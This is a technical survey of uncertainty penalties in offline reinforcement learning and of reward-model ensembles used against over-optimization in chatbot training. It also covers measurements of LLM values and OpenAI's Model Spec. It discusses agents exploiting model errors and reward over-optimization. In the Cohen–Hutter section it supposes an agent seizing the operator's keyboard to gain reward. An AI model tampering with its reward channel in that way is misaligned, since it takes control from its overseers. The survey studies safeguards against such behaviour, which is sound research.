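When researchers ask a model about its values directly, instead of interpreting its answers to thousands of requests, the results depend heavily on which replies the model may give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and the other from the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

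When models had to pick a side every time, the correlation for Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. But when models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains both changes. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, they did so 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Dropping these answers removed weak preferences, and the firm ones that remained matched the forced choices better. When neutrality was allowed in the dilemmas too, many models made so few firm choices that there was little left to rank. A correlation near zero in that condition doesn't mean a model's choices contradict its stated values.

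The answer options given to models can make a disagreement measure misleading. Twelve undecided models that must choose between A and B may split six to six and look as if they hold conflicting views. They could also share a habit, such as choosing the first option, and look unanimous. If the models can answer "depends" and all twelve do, a measure based on the spread of their answers would show no disagreement, even though they agree that the question is open.

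The stress test let models answer freely, but it has a similar problem. If every model hedged and scored 3 on both scales, D would be zero, however hard the request was. Rewriting requests to lean toward one value makes hedging more difficult, so the amount of disagreement partly reflects how hard the user pushes. Mahajan and colleagues recommend modeling neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them. Even then, "depends" can mean either that a model is undecided or that its answer varies with the circumstances. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on whose secret is at stake, so a model that answers "depends" may still have a definite view about every actual case.

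### The October 2026 revision

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values and removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Under these values, models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and take care in what they do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

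The five values still have to be weighed against one another. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and notes that the values often conflict, while the order of authority is basically unchanged. Its main new criticism is that several considerations already support the answers in many of the added examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The child in Alexander's example has the same problem after learning the word "happy" only from clear cases.

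For some hard cases, the new text leaves the decision to the user. If a model expects that someone will regret sending an angry email, it can raise the possibility and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the person's decision. This can work even when it is unsettled which option is better, because the model doesn't have to know.

Written principles that rely more on judgment could remove contradictions between specific rules but give models more room to differ. Disagreement among models would then be a weaker sign of defects in the text. Neither the stress test of the April 2025 version nor the audit of the August 2026 version can show whether this has happened.

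*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec. OpenAI has also asked the public where they disagree with the balance the Spec strikes. The replies could reveal objections that no comparison of models would find, because people can reject a clear rule that every model follows.

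## Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning

An optimizer that compares millions of options needs a rule for handling disagreement among evaluators. The usual rule is to lower each option's estimated value by an amount that grows with the uncertainty about it, then maximize the adjusted value. Most formulas for this uncertainty penalty date from 2020 to 2022 and come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded data and can't experiment.

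### Learning from records alone

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and can't collect more during training. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records to train an agent on and good reason not to let it experiment on patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Levine, Kumar and colleagues, is a tutorial on this kind of learning.

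Many methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A standard method called Q-learning repeatedly moves each estimate toward a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there.

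Choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to select an overestimate. Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 6.5. If the dataset has little data on one of the actions, so that its error has a standard deviation of 3, that action has the highest estimate about 31% of the time instead of 10%.

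An agent that could experiment would try an action it had overestimated, get a lower reward than it expected and correct its estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so the error remains and also spreads to the value of the preceding state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 1.5 at every step would eventually make the values about 150 too high.

### Penalties on predictions

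Some methods use the records to train a model that predicts the next state, and then let the agent practice inside the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from each imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The function u measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized total reward in the model can't exceed its total reward in the real environment. Maximizing the penalized total therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the real total. If rewards stay between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a λ of 99 is enough. λ has to be this large because one wrong prediction can change every reward that follows.

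Nobody can check the true error without experimenting, so the practical version of MOPO uses a substitute. It trains several networks, each of which predicts the next state and how noisy that prediction is, and sets the penalty to the largest noise that any network predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says that methods like MOPO typically measure ensemble disagreement, but the original MOPO did not. If every network predicted a different next state with little noise, the penalty would be small.

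Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, did compare the networks' predictions with one another. With f₁, f₂ and so on as the predicted next states, their measure is the largest gap between any two:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the gap exceeds a threshold, the agent moves to an artificial halt state, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. When Kidambi and colleagues removed this safeguard, agents learned well at first, but on three of the four simulated robots they could get worse after a few hundred rounds of training, apparently because they exploited the model's errors. MOPO's softer penalty lets an agent pass through a few uncertain states if the reward beyond them is high enough.

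Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to real robots. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is mathematically equivalent to planning with a halt state whose reward is zero rather than negative.

An agent trained with a penalty on uncertain predictions can do better than any attempt in its training records. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated animal learning to run and changed the reward so that the animal had to jump as well. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 on the new task, while MOPO, their method that uses such a penalty, scored 4,017.

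But the penalty doesn't reliably preserve good behavior found in the records. D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, scales its scores so that 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert. On a D4RL task that involves controlling a one-legged hopper, with records that include expert behavior, plain imitation scored 112 and MOPO scored 24. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) still lists this as a weakness of the method.

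### Penalties on value estimates

The penalty can also apply directly to estimated values. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained N value functions and used the lowest estimate for each action. If the estimates are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average about

m − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) · σ

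where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations and π is the usual constant. That number is about 0.6 for 2 value functions, 1.6 for 10 and 3.0 for 500. Taking the minimum is therefore another way to penalize disagreement, and adding members makes the penalty heavier.

On another hopper task, the method needed 500 value functions to learn stably because they extrapolated alike. Training makes their estimates agree for recorded actions. At a distance k from a recorded action, the spread of the estimates is roughly k times the spread of their slopes, so estimates with identical slopes continue to agree as the agent moves away. EDAC, the improved method in the same paper, adds a training term that pushes the slopes apart, and it needed as few as a tenth as many value functions.

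In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), Jin, Yang and Wang use a penalty Γ(s, a) that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error in every one-step update of the values. Subtracting Γ from each update gives a lower confidence bound on the value. For linear models, they prove that Γ can be a constant times the spread from the earlier two-feature example.

Agents that can experiment often add an uncertainty term to their value estimates, so that they investigate whatever they are unsure about. Jin, Yang and Wang subtract the term because an offline agent can't investigate. They prove that, for linear problems, no method can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee than theirs.

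A single choice shows why subtracting Γ helps. Let m be an action's estimated value, v its true value, and Γ a bound on the difference between them. Suppose the agent chooses action a because it has the highest m − Γ, while the truly best action is b. Then

v(a) ≥ m(a) − Γ(a) ≥ m(b) − Γ(b) ≥ v(b) − 2Γ(b)

The agent loses at most 2Γ(b), which depends only on how well the records cover the best action, b. If it chose the action with the highest m instead, it could lose as much as Γ(a) + Γ(b), which also depends on the uncertainty of the chosen action, a. Maximizing m tends to select actions with large uncertainty.

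### One choice under five rules

Suppose five value functions each estimate the values of two actions. The records cover action A well, and its estimates are 9.5, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 10.5. The records hardly cover action B, and its estimates are 9, 9, 13, 17 and 17. The standard deviations are 0.5 for A and 4 for B. MOPO and MOReL measure uncertainty about the next state, but here we apply every rule to the values to compare the rules.

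| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 13 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 standard deviations | 9.75 | 11 | B |
| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | 9.5 | 9 | A |
| Lowest estimate | 9.5 | 9 | A |
| Halt at −100 if estimates differ by more than 5 | 10 | −100 | A |

The choice switches from B to A when the penalty's weight passes about 0.86. We can't tell from the ten estimates whether the right weight is above or below that. Choosing A gains 1 if B is really worth 9 but loses 7 if B is really worth 17. The threshold for the halt state and the number of value functions are equally arbitrary. To set any of them well, we need to know how the spread relates to the actual error.

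### How well the penalties track error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two simulated robots. They trained ensembles on one set of records and checked the ensembles' predictions on records from other policies. For a harder test, they trained agents inside the models without any penalty and picked out those whose predicted rewards most exceeded their real ones. They then replayed these agents' actions in the true simulator to measure each prediction's error. The table shows the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error.

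| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other records | Half-cheetah, exploiting agents | Hopper, other records | Hopper, exploiting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| One member's divergence from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

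The standard deviation, which combines predicted noise with disagreement, did best in every column, but only by a small margin. The penalty in the last row, which compares entire predicted distributions using KL divergence, is nearly useless, so how we calculate disagreement matters a great deal. Accurate penalties matter most when agents are exploiting the model, but for the half-cheetah, all three of the better penalties became less accurate in that case.

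Lu and colleagues found that the successful penalties tracked prediction error more closely than distance from the training data. An ensemble's estimated uncertainty was sometimes low for states far from that data. This supports premise 4, that distance doesn't track disagreement, but only for predictions about simulated robots.

The way an ensemble trains can also undermine its penalty. In many methods, including EDAC, all the value functions learn from one shared target that is already pessimistic. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that this can produce estimates that are too optimistic. A straight line through two points, at positions 0 and 1, illustrates why. Its height at position 2 is twice its height at 1 minus its height at 0. If pessimism lowers the left point by 3 and the right point by 1, the line rises by 1 at position 2. In a value function, such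 a rise can exceed the amount the method subtracts at the end.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, the penalty can't turn into a bonus if each value function learns only from its own estimates and the penalty is applied at the end. They also ran 1,000 small random simulations with shared targets, and the penalty became a bonus in 221 of them. Their own method keeps the networks separate, and it clearly beat earlier methods on difficult maze tasks. Ensembles that approximate separate networks with less computation did not match it on those tasks. EDAC uses shared targets and still does well on benchmarks, so shared targets don't always cause harm, but the spread of an ensemble's estimates is more trustworthy when each network's errors affect only its own later estimates.

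### Calibrating the penalty

Even a penalty that ranks errors correctly has no natural scale. A standard deviation of 0.5 across the ensemble may be large on one task and negligible on another. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) rescales the standard deviation using conformal prediction. The method sets aside some of the records and, for each state in them, measures the difference between the state's estimated value and the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then finds a number q that is at least as large as a chosen share of these errors, and divides the standard deviation by q. A standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 0.25 if q is 2, and 5 if q is 0.1. When the result is well above 1, the method treats the state as poorly covered and learns a more cautious value for it.

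Upadhyay notes that this rescales a whole task and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular state. The held-out records also come from the same source as the training records, so they measure the size of errors in familiar states, whereas the penalty is meant for unfamiliar ones.

UNIQ also subtracts κ times the spread directly. On two tasks, subtracting the full spread (κ = 1) led to lower scores than subtracting nothing. A simulated walker scored 77.4 with the subtraction and 82.5 without it, and a hopper that learned from mixed records scored 13.7 with it and 58.1 without it. Upadhyay concludes that no single κ suits every task.

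The full method, which chooses κ separately for each task and sets it to zero for this hopper task, averaged 59.4 over four tasks. With κ = 0 on every task, the average was 57.7. Each figure comes from a single training run and is too noisy for such a small difference to mean much. The full method scored 59.3 on the hopper task in this comparison but 101.6 in the paper's main results.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 across nine tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on and 92.9 for EDAC. UNIQ's main advantage over EDAC is that it uses about a tenth of the memory. After six years of work on these penalties, researchers still choose how strong to make them largely by tuning.

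### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked what a pessimistic agent could achieve with unlimited computing power. Their agent starts with a set of world-models, programs that predict observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each a prior probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

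At every step, the agent ranks the models by the probability it assigns them and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their total probability exceeds β. If β is 0.95 and four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, it keeps the first three. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of the kept models, and follows the policy for which that lowest value is highest.

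Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own best worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls toward zero.

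By their main safety theorem, if an event has never happened and is within certain limits of complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it, so the event will probably never happen unless the mentor causes it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof relies on a world-model that is identical to the true model except that if E ever happens, every later reward is zero. This doom model makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, so no evidence before then can make it less probable relative to the true model. As long as it remains among the top models, any policy that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers a policy with a positive worst case, and if there isn't one, it defers to the mentor.

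The doom model could still drop out if the agent lost confidence in the truth. A standard result about random processes limits that risk: the probability of the true model ever falls to 1/c of its starting value with a chance of at most 1/c. If w is the doom model's prior probability, then

P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

This can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side is far below zero. To guarantee a 99% chance, β would have to be 0.99999999.

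As β approaches 1, the agent also becomes almost certain never to take an action the mentor would never take, provided that ruling out the action isn't too hard to compute. Cohen and other colleagues later showed that a small KL divergence from a trusted policy doesn't guarantee this. The agent can still outperform its mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to favor the first.

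The agent respects precedent and is cautious about new events because models that agree about everything so far can disagree about what comes next, and it plans for the worst of them. This argument uses no measure of distance between states, but the prior partly serves as one, as it did for linear models. A doom model gets more prior probability when its event is simple to describe, so a given β protects better against simple events than against complicated ones.

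The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. Malaria has never been eradicated, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave that to the mentor. This is stricter than premise 1, which allows new outcomes if every acceptable value function favors them.

The result assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that real rewards always stay above some small positive number. It also depends on trusting the mentor not to cause a catastrophe. The performance guarantees apply only in the long run. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent could run only with a very simple set of models, and they hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution.

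### What will happen and how good it is

Most of these penalties measure uncertainty about what will happen. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward function. In practice, MOPO's networks also predict the reward, but they learn it from the rewards recorded in the dataset. If those rewards leave out something people care about, every network's predictions will too.

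Cohen and Hutter's agent is a partial exception, because its world-models can differ about what the reward depends on. Suppose an operator types in the reward at a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another, it is how satisfied the operators are. Both fit the evidence, but only the first predicts a high reward for seizing the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward for seizing it. Cohen and Hutter offer this as an informal motivation for pessimism and say that it doesn't settle the matter.

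Even when the reward is known, uncertainty about what will happen can be the wrong thing to penalize. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator, whose perfect predictions reduced every penalty on prediction error to zero. According to the theory behind the penalties, the agents should have improved. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method with such a penalty, with RAVL, the method Sims and colleagues proposed instead. "Medium" records come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" records add expert behavior.

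| Robot and records | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The failure arises because these methods simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states, to stop errors from building up. Some states can be reached on the last simulated step but never earlier. Training uses the estimated values of these states as targets for the states before them, but never simulates actions from them, so nothing corrects the estimates. If one estimate is too high, training passes the error back to other states, and the agent learns to head for the overvalued state.

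Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a simple two-dimensional world with perfect predictions. The agent's value estimates grew without limit, and it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary state at the edge of its reach. Correcting the values of 0.4% of the states it visited solved the problem.

RAVL penalizes disagreement about values instead of predictions. It trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate, as An and colleagues did. The estimates differ most for states at the edge, because training never corrects the estimates there. Penalties on predictions had worked on the benchmark largely by accident, since most edge states are far from the recorded data, where predictions also tend to be least certain. Sims and colleagues add that learned models for these benchmarks are already very accurate. Penalties on predictions may still be necessary on tasks where the models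 are less accurate.

RAVL's value functions can differ in how much reward they predict the agent will collect, but these differences don't measure whether the reward is the right one. Suppose the laboratory with the program that may be conscious has records that give a reward for every successful run. Every member of an ensemble could predict exactly what a thousand new copies would do and how much reward they would earn. The penalty would then be zero, even though people disagree about whether to start the copies at all.

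## Ensembles of reward models in preference learning

The penalties in offline reinforcement learning mostly guard against wrong predictions about what will happen. Training a chatbot involves almost no uncertainty of that kind, because each action adds a word to an answer. The uncertain part is the reward, which a model has to learn from comparisons between answers, so disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is about how good an answer is.

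### Three ways to combine the scores

To build an ensemble, developers usually train several copies of a reward model on the same comparisons and vary only the random numbers, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. Each copy scores an answer, and a rule turns the scores into one number for the chatbot to maximize. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three such rules. For k models with scores r₁ to r_k, they are the mean r̄, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

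r̄ − (λ/k) · [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_k − r̄)²]

Suppose five models give response A scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and all five give response B a score of 0.5. A's scores have a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 16)/5 = 4.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −1 | 0.5 | B |
| Minimum | −3 | 0.5 | B |

The variance rule switches from A to B when λ passes 0.125. A single absurdly high score can inflate the mean, as in Steiner's example of the meal that one model out of ten rated 1,000. The minimum avoids overestimating an answer as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate it.

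If the five models represented five acceptable readings of human values, the comparison would be unsettled, because four rank A higher and one ranks B higher. All three rules choose a response despite this disagreement, and their combined scores don't show whether the models agreed.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who can change how much each of K models counts in the average. The weights q₁ to q_K start out equal, at 1/K each, and the adversary pays β times the KL divergence for moving them. The adversary therefore picks the weights that minimize

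Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(K·qᵢ)

At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one model to another can't lower the total. This requires rᵢ + β log(K·qᵢ) to have the same value, c, for every model, so qᵢ = (1/K) · e^((c − rᵢ)/β). The total is the weighted average of these equal values, so it is also c. Because the weights must add up to 1, we can solve for c:

c = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

E is the unweighted average over the models. For response A with β = 1, the average of e^(−r) is (4 × 0.135 + 20.09)/5, or about 4.13, and the score is −log 4.13 ≈ −1.42. The adversary raises the weight of the dissenting model from 20% to 97%, which lowers A's weighted average to −2.87 and incurs a penalty of 1.45.

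When β is very large, moving the weights costs too much, so they stay equal and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, moving them costs nothing, so all the weight goes to the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, then E[e^(−r/β)] = e^(−μ/β + v/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

μ − v/(2β)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance rule is only an approximation because it leaves out features such as skew. The table shows response A's score under the exact formula and under the approximation.

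| β | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −19 |

B scores 0.5 throughout, so the exact formula prefers B once β falls below about 4.8. At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives A a score far below that of any model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores give only a poor estimate of a distribution's shape. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. They estimate the variance by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, which would give A a variance of 5 and a score of −1.5 at β = 1.

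Chatbot training usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, and the weight of that penalty is also called β. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same value for both βs, so that nobody has to tune λ, though they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes. The suggestion can also make λ very large. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of 0.01, which would imply λ = 50 and a score of −199 for A, but they report using λ values of 0.1 and 0.5.

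The same paper derives a version with the signs reversed, β log E[e^(r/β)], which gives A a score of 1.78 at β = 1. It assumes that a response's chance of being optimal rises exponentially with its reward, then averages that chance over the possible rewards. This favors responses that might be excellent. Hahami and colleagues describe it as the Bayesian answer for someone who isn't worried about robustness. The formula therefore provides a way to score responses cautiously but doesn't determine whether caution is warranted.

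The five scores could also come from people, or from a distributional reward model that predicts the range of people's ratings. If the scores are five estimates of one true reward, more data should show whether the −3 is a mistake. But if they are five people's considered ratings, the −3 needs no correction. Choosing β is then a moral rather than a statistical decision about how much one person's strong objection counts against four people's mild approval, and using the minimum score gives everyone a veto.

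### Scores need a common zero

Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that if this constant differs between the models in an ensemble, the minimum and median of their scores are meaningless.

In the example, the fifth model scores A at −3 and B at 0.5, so it prefers B by 3.5 points. Adding 10 to both scores leaves that preference unchanged but reverses the results of the minimum and the variance rule. The last column of the table shifts each model's two scores to average zero.

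| Rule | Original scores (A, B) | Fifth model plus 10 (A, B) | Centered on zero (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1, 0.5: choose A | 3, 2.5: choose A | 0.25, −0.25: choose A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −1, 0.5: choose B | 1, −5.5: choose A | −0.25, −0.75: choose A |
| Minimum | −3, 0.5: choose B | 2, 0.5: choose A | −1.75, −0.75: choose B |

The usual remedy is to center the scores during training. If r⁺ is a model's score for the preferred response in a pair and r⁻ is its score for the other, the model minimizes the average over all pairs of

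log(1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻))) + γ(r⁺ + r⁻)²

The first term is the ordinary loss for comparisons. The second term, with a small weight γ, pulls the sum of the two responses' scores toward zero. Eisenstein and colleagues print the second term with a plus sign in a quantity that training maximizes, which would push scores away from zero. The sign there has to be negative. *RewardUQ* uses the correct sign. Its loss also keeps each model's weights near their random starting values so that the models stay different.

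Centering removes the arbitrary constants but doesn't restore the original choices. The variance rule now chooses A, because centering two responses gives them opposite scores with equal variance. B had no variance at first only because all five models happened to score it 0.5. With many responses to each prompt, centering puts a typical training response near zero, so the variance measures disagreement about how a response compares with a typical one. That is a reasonable convention, but the comparisons alone don't require it. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* had the same problem, since its worst case depended on the choice of a zero point.

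Another remedy is to score every response relative to a reference response. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) subtract the reference's score before searching for the worst plausible reward function. They do this to prevent excessive pessimism, but it also cancels any constant added to a model's scores. With B as the reference, A's relative scores are 1.5 four times and −3.5 once, whatever constant we add to the fifth model's scores, and both cautious rules choose B. If A were the reference, both would choose A. The reference response has the same advantage as the status quo in Bewley's theory.

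Their method also looks for one reward function that gives the chatbot's responses a low average score, instead of taking the minimum score for each response separately. Suppose one model scores two responses 4 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 4. Taking the minimum for each response gives an average of 0, although each model's average is 2. The method calculates uncertainty from the features in a single reward model's last layer, using much the same formula as the earlier two-feature example, so it doesn't keep several models in memory. This uncertainty therefore measures distance from the training data and can't show whether people disagree.

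The scale of the scores can also vary between models. If a model's scores agree with every comparison in its training data, doubling them lowers the ordinary loss, so the scale depends partly on when training stops. Doubling a model's scores also doubles its influence on the ensemble's mean. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) normalizes each model's outputs separately before averaging them.

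One test of reward model ensembles used a small simulated world with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The agent that gathered the training data rarely went outside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and a single reward model sometimes gave high scores to places there. When new agents were trained from scratch on a single model's rewards, many did much worse than the original agent, and some earned almost no reward. When they were trained on the average of five models' rewards, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The models made different mistakes about the outer room, so averaging reduced the errors. All the labels came from a known reward function, so the models disagreed entirely because of missing data.

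### Tests against a simulated judge

To measure over-optimization, researchers need to know the true quality of every answer, and asking people to judge them all would be too expensive. Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. It chose the better answer in each training pair, and much smaller reward models, most of them with 44 million parameters, learned from its choices. The researchers then optimized a chatbot against the small models and used the gold model to score the chatbot's answers.

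The training data came in two versions, one with the gold model's own labels and one with 25% of the labels reversed at random to roughly match how often human judges typically disagree. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

One way to optimize was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, all three rules raised the final gold score over the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimization, but the minimum and the variance rule did not.

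The other way was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the chatbot itself in small steps. With PPO, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimization required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. In most cases, ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

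Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five models' scores during PPO. When the chatbot maximized their mean score, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Adding a variance penalty of λ = 0.1 limited the rise with noisy labels to about 20%. These results are direct evidence that optimization can lead toward answers that evaluators disagree about, at least when the evaluators are fitted models.

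We can learn little about unsettled values from the experiment, because the gold model gives every answer a definite score. The noise in the labels is also random error rather than real disagreement. If a quarter of people sincerely preferred the other answer in some pair, their labels would look the same as random errors, and scoring against the gold model would count them all as mistakes. The 75% gain therefore measures how well the ensemble recovered one judge's opinions from imperfect data. With enough data, the models would also stop disagreeing, as in the earlier example of a 60% preference. Eisenstein and colleagues trained ensembles on human preferences and found that they still missed errors that all their members shared.

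### Ensembles without a reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implied reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the chatbot to its probability under the reference policy, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. DPO can also over-optimize, making answers better at first and then worse as training continues.

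*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) applies the minimum rule to DPO. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains a separate policy on each. It gives each response the lowest probability any policy assigns it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To remove the unknown constants, the theoretical version uses the other parts of the data to estimate each policy's average implied reward on responses to the same prompt.

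Leaving out that correction, suppose one policy gives responses A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. The minimums are 10% for A and 30% for B, which rescale to 25% and 75%. To sample from this combination, the method draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. In this example, it accepts 40% of draws. If the policies had no responses in common, it would reject every draw. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" after too many rejections, so disagreement between the policies would lead it to abstain.

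PEPO's shortfall relative to any other policy provably depends on how well the data cover that policy's responses. Ordinary DPO lacks this protection, because responses missing from the data can make it perform badly even if a good policy would never use them. The proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses. The main experiments use a faster approximation that combines PEPO's policies one word or word fragment at a time. After PEPO, answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat the starting model's answers 76% of the time, compared with 71% and 70% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimization. Two or three policies worked best, since splitting the data further leaves each policy with less to learn from.

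PEPO assumes that one true reward generated all the preferences, and its main dataset, UltraFeedback, contains an AI model's judgments rather than people's. The theory also requires repeated comparisons to be spread evenly across the parts of the data. If people were divided 60–40 on a question, every part would contain roughly the same division, so the policies would agree about it. Giving each part a different group of judges might preserve their disagreement, but Barla and colleagues didn't test this, and their proof wouldn't cover it.

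### Using disagreement to decide what to ask

Penalizing disagreement isn't the only way to respond to it. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use an ensemble to decide which prompts need outside judgments. The chatbot writes 20 responses to each prompt, and every reward model votes for the response it scores highest. If pⱼ is the share of votes for response j, the disagreement is the vote entropy

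−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

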